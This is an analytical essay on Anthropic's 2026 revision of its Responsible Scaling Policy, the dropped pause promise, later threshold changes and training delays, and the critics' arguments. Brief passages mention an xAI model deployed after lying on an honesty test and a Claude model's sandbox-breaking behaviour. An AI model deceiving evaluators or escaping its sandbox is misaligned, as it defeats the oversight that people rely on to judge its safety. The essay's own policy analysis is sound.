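Anthropic's third reason was that a single company might find the strongest safeguards very hard or impossible to put in place. It cited RAND's statement that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible", although Anthropic's own recommendations call for something closer to the less demanding SL4. Karnofsky doubted that Anthropic could protect its models against state-backed attackers within two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its work so heavily that the effect would be similar. But the last sentence of commitment IV applies when a company cannot put adequate safeguards in place, so that difficulty is hardly a reason to withdraw the promise.

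Anthropic has not said that it has left the Seoul agreement, and its voluntary-commitments page still lists the agreement beside the RSP. The same entry covers Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate December 2025 document on legal requirements. The page describes the RSP as evolving while "maintaining this fundamental commitment to safety", but does not mention that the RSP no longer contains the pause promise.

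### The dispute over the change

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. A commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that caution is a matter of conduct, so a developer that moves as fast as its least careful rival is no longer careful. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation.

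Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made the same case to *TIME*. He said it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. All this may be true, but the competition was already well known when Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments.

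Kaplan also described a scenario in which others went ahead and Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk". That is a strong assumption, because a second company with a dangerous model gives thieves another target, gives users another product to misuse, and puts more pressure on everyone else to keep up. Version 3.0 is more cautious than Kaplan's scenario because it requires Anthropic to analyse its marginal risk and have the analysis approved.

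Karnofsky argues that the old policy made candid reporting harder at Anthropic. Declaring that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 could have forced the company to pause and done it great damage. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but he expected candid reports to be easier to write once a bad result no longer had such severe consequences.

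A critical commenter on the post drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that a company whose judgement is distorted by the prospect of a pause may be unable to govern itself, and that removing the pause leaves it free to release unsafe models. Karnofsky replied that he was describing ordinary psychological pressure, not pressure from executives. Even so, his account exposes a weakness in commitment IV, under which a company judges its own models and suffers the consequences of an unfavourable answer. Anthropic could have reduced the pressure by having outsiders judge its models. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers would need to assess the risk. The reviewers can publish criticism but cannot stop a model.

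Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone. He expects a long period in which Anthropic can neither show that the risks are low nor convince others that they are high, and he thinks that stopping during it would look like a false alarm. He does not rule out a future unilateral pause, but he objects to promising one in advance. He does not believe that any frontier AI company would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. If he is right, the last sentence of commitment IV never realistically described what the signatories would do.

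Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive. They think that dropping the pause promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and justifies going ahead will attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the same transparency. They would have liked Anthropic to make more promises that do not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

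They ultimately prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They especially value the Risk Reports, which cover internal models and explain decisions to proceed. Losing the pause promise also troubled them less because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They say that whether the revision does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond. Their judgement is about which policy is better, and it does not settle whether the revision breaks a promise.

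In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is mainly concerned with the broken promise. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He does not argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, but he writes that people had relied on the old policy and that the company should face the consequences of abandoning it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

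Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that its escape clause was public. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding promise, and asks critics to judge the changes on their merits. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, saying that much of version 1.0 and many statements by staff had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this reflected poor judgement. The right to revise is also a weaker defence for the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic made publicly alongside other companies and cannot amend by a vote of its own board.

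Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's new commitments are only statements of intent. He overstates the case when he writes that Anthropic is now willing to cross dangerous thresholds first unless others have explicitly committed not to. Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay when it has a clear lead, although Anthropic can amend the appendix by the same procedure it used to remove the pause promise. Karnofsky responds that revision is far from easy, since he began pushing for this one in February 2025 and it took a year. Mowshowitz still expects Anthropic to go ahead with almost any model, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

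## What Anthropic and its critics did after the revision (March to December 2026)

Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times between April and July 2026 without restoring the pause promise. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold on which its remaining promises to delay depend. On 30 November, it announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, although its policy probably did not require this.

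### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

The only new statement about pausing came in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April. Anthropic writes there that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even in cases that Appendix A does not cover. This does not oblige Anthropic to pause, since it can strongly consider a pause and decide against it. Anthropic called the statement a clarification, because version 3.0 had also left it free to pause. The two promises to delay in Appendix A did not change.

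Two thresholds did change. Until May, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help expert teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, it has covered models that can stand in for a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the weapons need only be about as damaging as COVID-19. A model must now give more help to reach the threshold, but the weapon can be less destructive, so the new threshold is not clearly stricter or looser.

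The threshold for automated AI research matters more here because it determines which models count as "highly capable" and so when the promises to delay can apply. Anthropic meets it if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably involve automated research. Version 3.1 specified that "progress" refers to AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain each year, so progress has doubled in speed if one year brings an 81-fold gain, which would normally take two years.

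Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, made the threshold harder to cross. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research. Suppose AI tools double the speed of progress, but a chip shortage halves it again. Under Version 3.1, this could have counted as crossing the threshold, because progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. It would not count under Version 3.4, because the actual pace would not have risen. Anthropic argues that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

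That is an argument about measurement, which even the narrow reading of the Seoul revision clause allows. It also means the promises to delay take effect later than they would have under version 3.1.

### Anthropic meets its AI research threshold

Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met even this higher threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card (the published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card's statement concerns a single model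 and the prospectus's concerns where the company expects its research to go.

Some outside evidence supports the announcement. Anthropic had let METR review its internal data and interview its staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI. METR's estimate covers a narrower range of abilities than the threshold does and uses a different baseline, the previous year.

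Version 2.2 put the burden of proof on Anthropic. So unless the company used the escape clause, an assessment it called uncertain might well have forced it to pause training equally capable models until it had ASL-4 security.

Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay only if it has a clear lead or all its close competitors are demonstrably safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead is unlikely.

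Commitment IV contains neither condition, but it does not require a company to stop just because a model is highly capable. Anthropic would also have to judge that the residual risk was too high. In November, it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If that judgement is sound, commitment IV did not require Anthropic to stop because of that risk. But the rating does not show whether the company could protect the model's weights from a state, which was the main purpose of ASL-4 security.

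Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, before it announced that it had met the threshold. Under the policy's schedule, the next report, with Anthropic's case for continuing, is due by February 2027.

### The Frontier Compliance Framework and California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, requires frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project argues that this document is much thinner than the RSP and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding mitigations to them. In her view, Anthropic is therefore legally bound only by a vague policy, not by the more detailed RSP.

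Anthropic explains the division differently. It wants the RSP to focus on its main measures against catastrophic risk "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face", and it deals with other legal requirements in separate documents. The RSP also uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, while SB 53 defines such terms with specific thresholds. These are good reasons to have two documents, but they do not explain why the one with legal force should require less.

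If Gallagher is right about the status of the two documents, California could not have enforced the pause promise even before Anthropic dropped it. Moving the promise into the legal framework would have given it only limited protection, because she finds nothing in current law to stop a company weakening its commitments. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would take in about every half hour at the annual revenue Gallagher reports, approaching $20 billion.

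She contrasts Anthropic with xAI, which set a 50 percent limit on how often a model could lie in an honesty test and still be deployed. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to that model. xAI ignored a rule that remained in its framework, whereas Anthropic changed its rule openly. A law that makes companies follow their published frameworks can address xAI's conduct but not Anthropic's.

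Gallagher concludes that the RSP failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone". This is similar to Anthropic's argument about collective action, but she draws a different lesson from it. She wants an independent body to write the standards, as one does for financial accounting in the United States, so that no company can rewrite the rules when they become expensive.

### When Anthropic held back

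Anthropic restricted its own models several times in 2026. In April, citing a leap in hacking ability, it gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but said it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. On 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

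The November measures went further because they also affected development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, presents them as first steps towards rules he would like to see in law. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage on the training delay. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January because it had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had reached. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

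| Measure | What prompted it | Did the RSP require it? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | Its hacking ability | No, because none of the RSP's thresholds concerns hacking | Anthropic released a similar model with safeguards two months later |
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | Security and alignment below Anthropic's new standard | Probably not, because neither condition for a mandatory delay seems to apply | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress, in January at the earliest |
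| Pause in general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers too weak for more capable models | No, because the RSP calls for strong classifiers but does not make release wait for them | Better classifiers |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research | The training of any model that advances the frontier | No, and Anthropic calls it an experiment | The passing of 14 days |

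Some press coverage merged two of these measures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model, although Amodei was writing about a model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain. The pause in releases is a separate measure with no fixed length. Johnson also quotes Amodei on another restriction that delayed full internal use of a frontier model while Anthropic continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

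The pause in releases closely resembles what commitment IV requires for deployment. Anthropic judged a safeguard inadequate and stopped releasing new frontier models until it could improve that safeguard. The pretraining delay is a similar measure for development. The 14-day wait is different because it ends on schedule, whatever Anthropic learns about the model.

None of these measures is tied to a threshold that Anthropic had set and published beforehand. The passage on the training delay mentions neither the AI research threshold nor the RSP, and does not specify the new standard. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell in January whether Anthropic has met the standard or simply decided to go ahead. Amodei writes that he hopes to "formalize" the steps over time, which suggests that Anthropic could still reverse them without amending any policy.

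He also rejects a general pause. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This undertaking is broader than the last sentence of commitment IV, since it appears to cover the company's whole enterprise and not one model. It is also a much weaker safeguard, because it has no threshold and depends on Anthropic changing its mind about AI in general.

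### How much the delays achieve

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

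The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research. Lifland's group estimates that it would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their result does not independently confirm Lifland's, because they used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, but even the 60-day wait in Gould and Bostock's title would provide only about four months.

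Still, these estimates measure time, so they can't show whether a delay would satisfy commitment IV, which is about risk. A delay of any length could satisfy it, but only if the safeguards were adequate by the end. The estimates are better evidence against the idea that the delay slows the race than against Amodei's stated purpose of improving security and alignment before training.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the delay might not set Anthropic back, because the company could have just finished pretraining other models and might spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false public statement of this kind would probably provoke a whistleblower. There are signs that the delay did set Anthropic back. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved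 dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Investors did not seem worried, and the shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that any delay would badly damage the company.

### The dispute over stopping alone

Employees of AI companies raised the problem of competition before Amodei did. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. By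 October, Anthropic was planning a policy framework on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Critics wanted Anthropic to change its own conduct first. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web covered it in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite its February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Amodei's essay, published six days later, answers part of this criticism with action but does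 not restore an advance commitment to pause.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude is far too short. He assumes that six more generations would take AI beyond Anthropic's control. The waits would then delay that by only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

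A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with a different calculation. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and a 60 percent chance when someone else does, then Anthropic would lower the odds by stopping alone. The figures are only illustrative, and the argument assumes that Anthropic's presence at the front improves the odds without speeding up the race, and that everyone else would behave the same if Anthropic stopped. Häggström would have reason to reject both assumptions. Lifland's group, by contrast, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown.

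Amodei wants legislation to bind every frontier company. He is open to limits on the computing power used for AI research, but Johnson reports that he prefers a rule "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland's group prefers limiting computing power. Amodei's preferred rule resembles the last sentence of commitment IV, which Anthropic and the other signatories had already voluntarily promised to follow, but under his proposal a government body could decide when a company had to stop.
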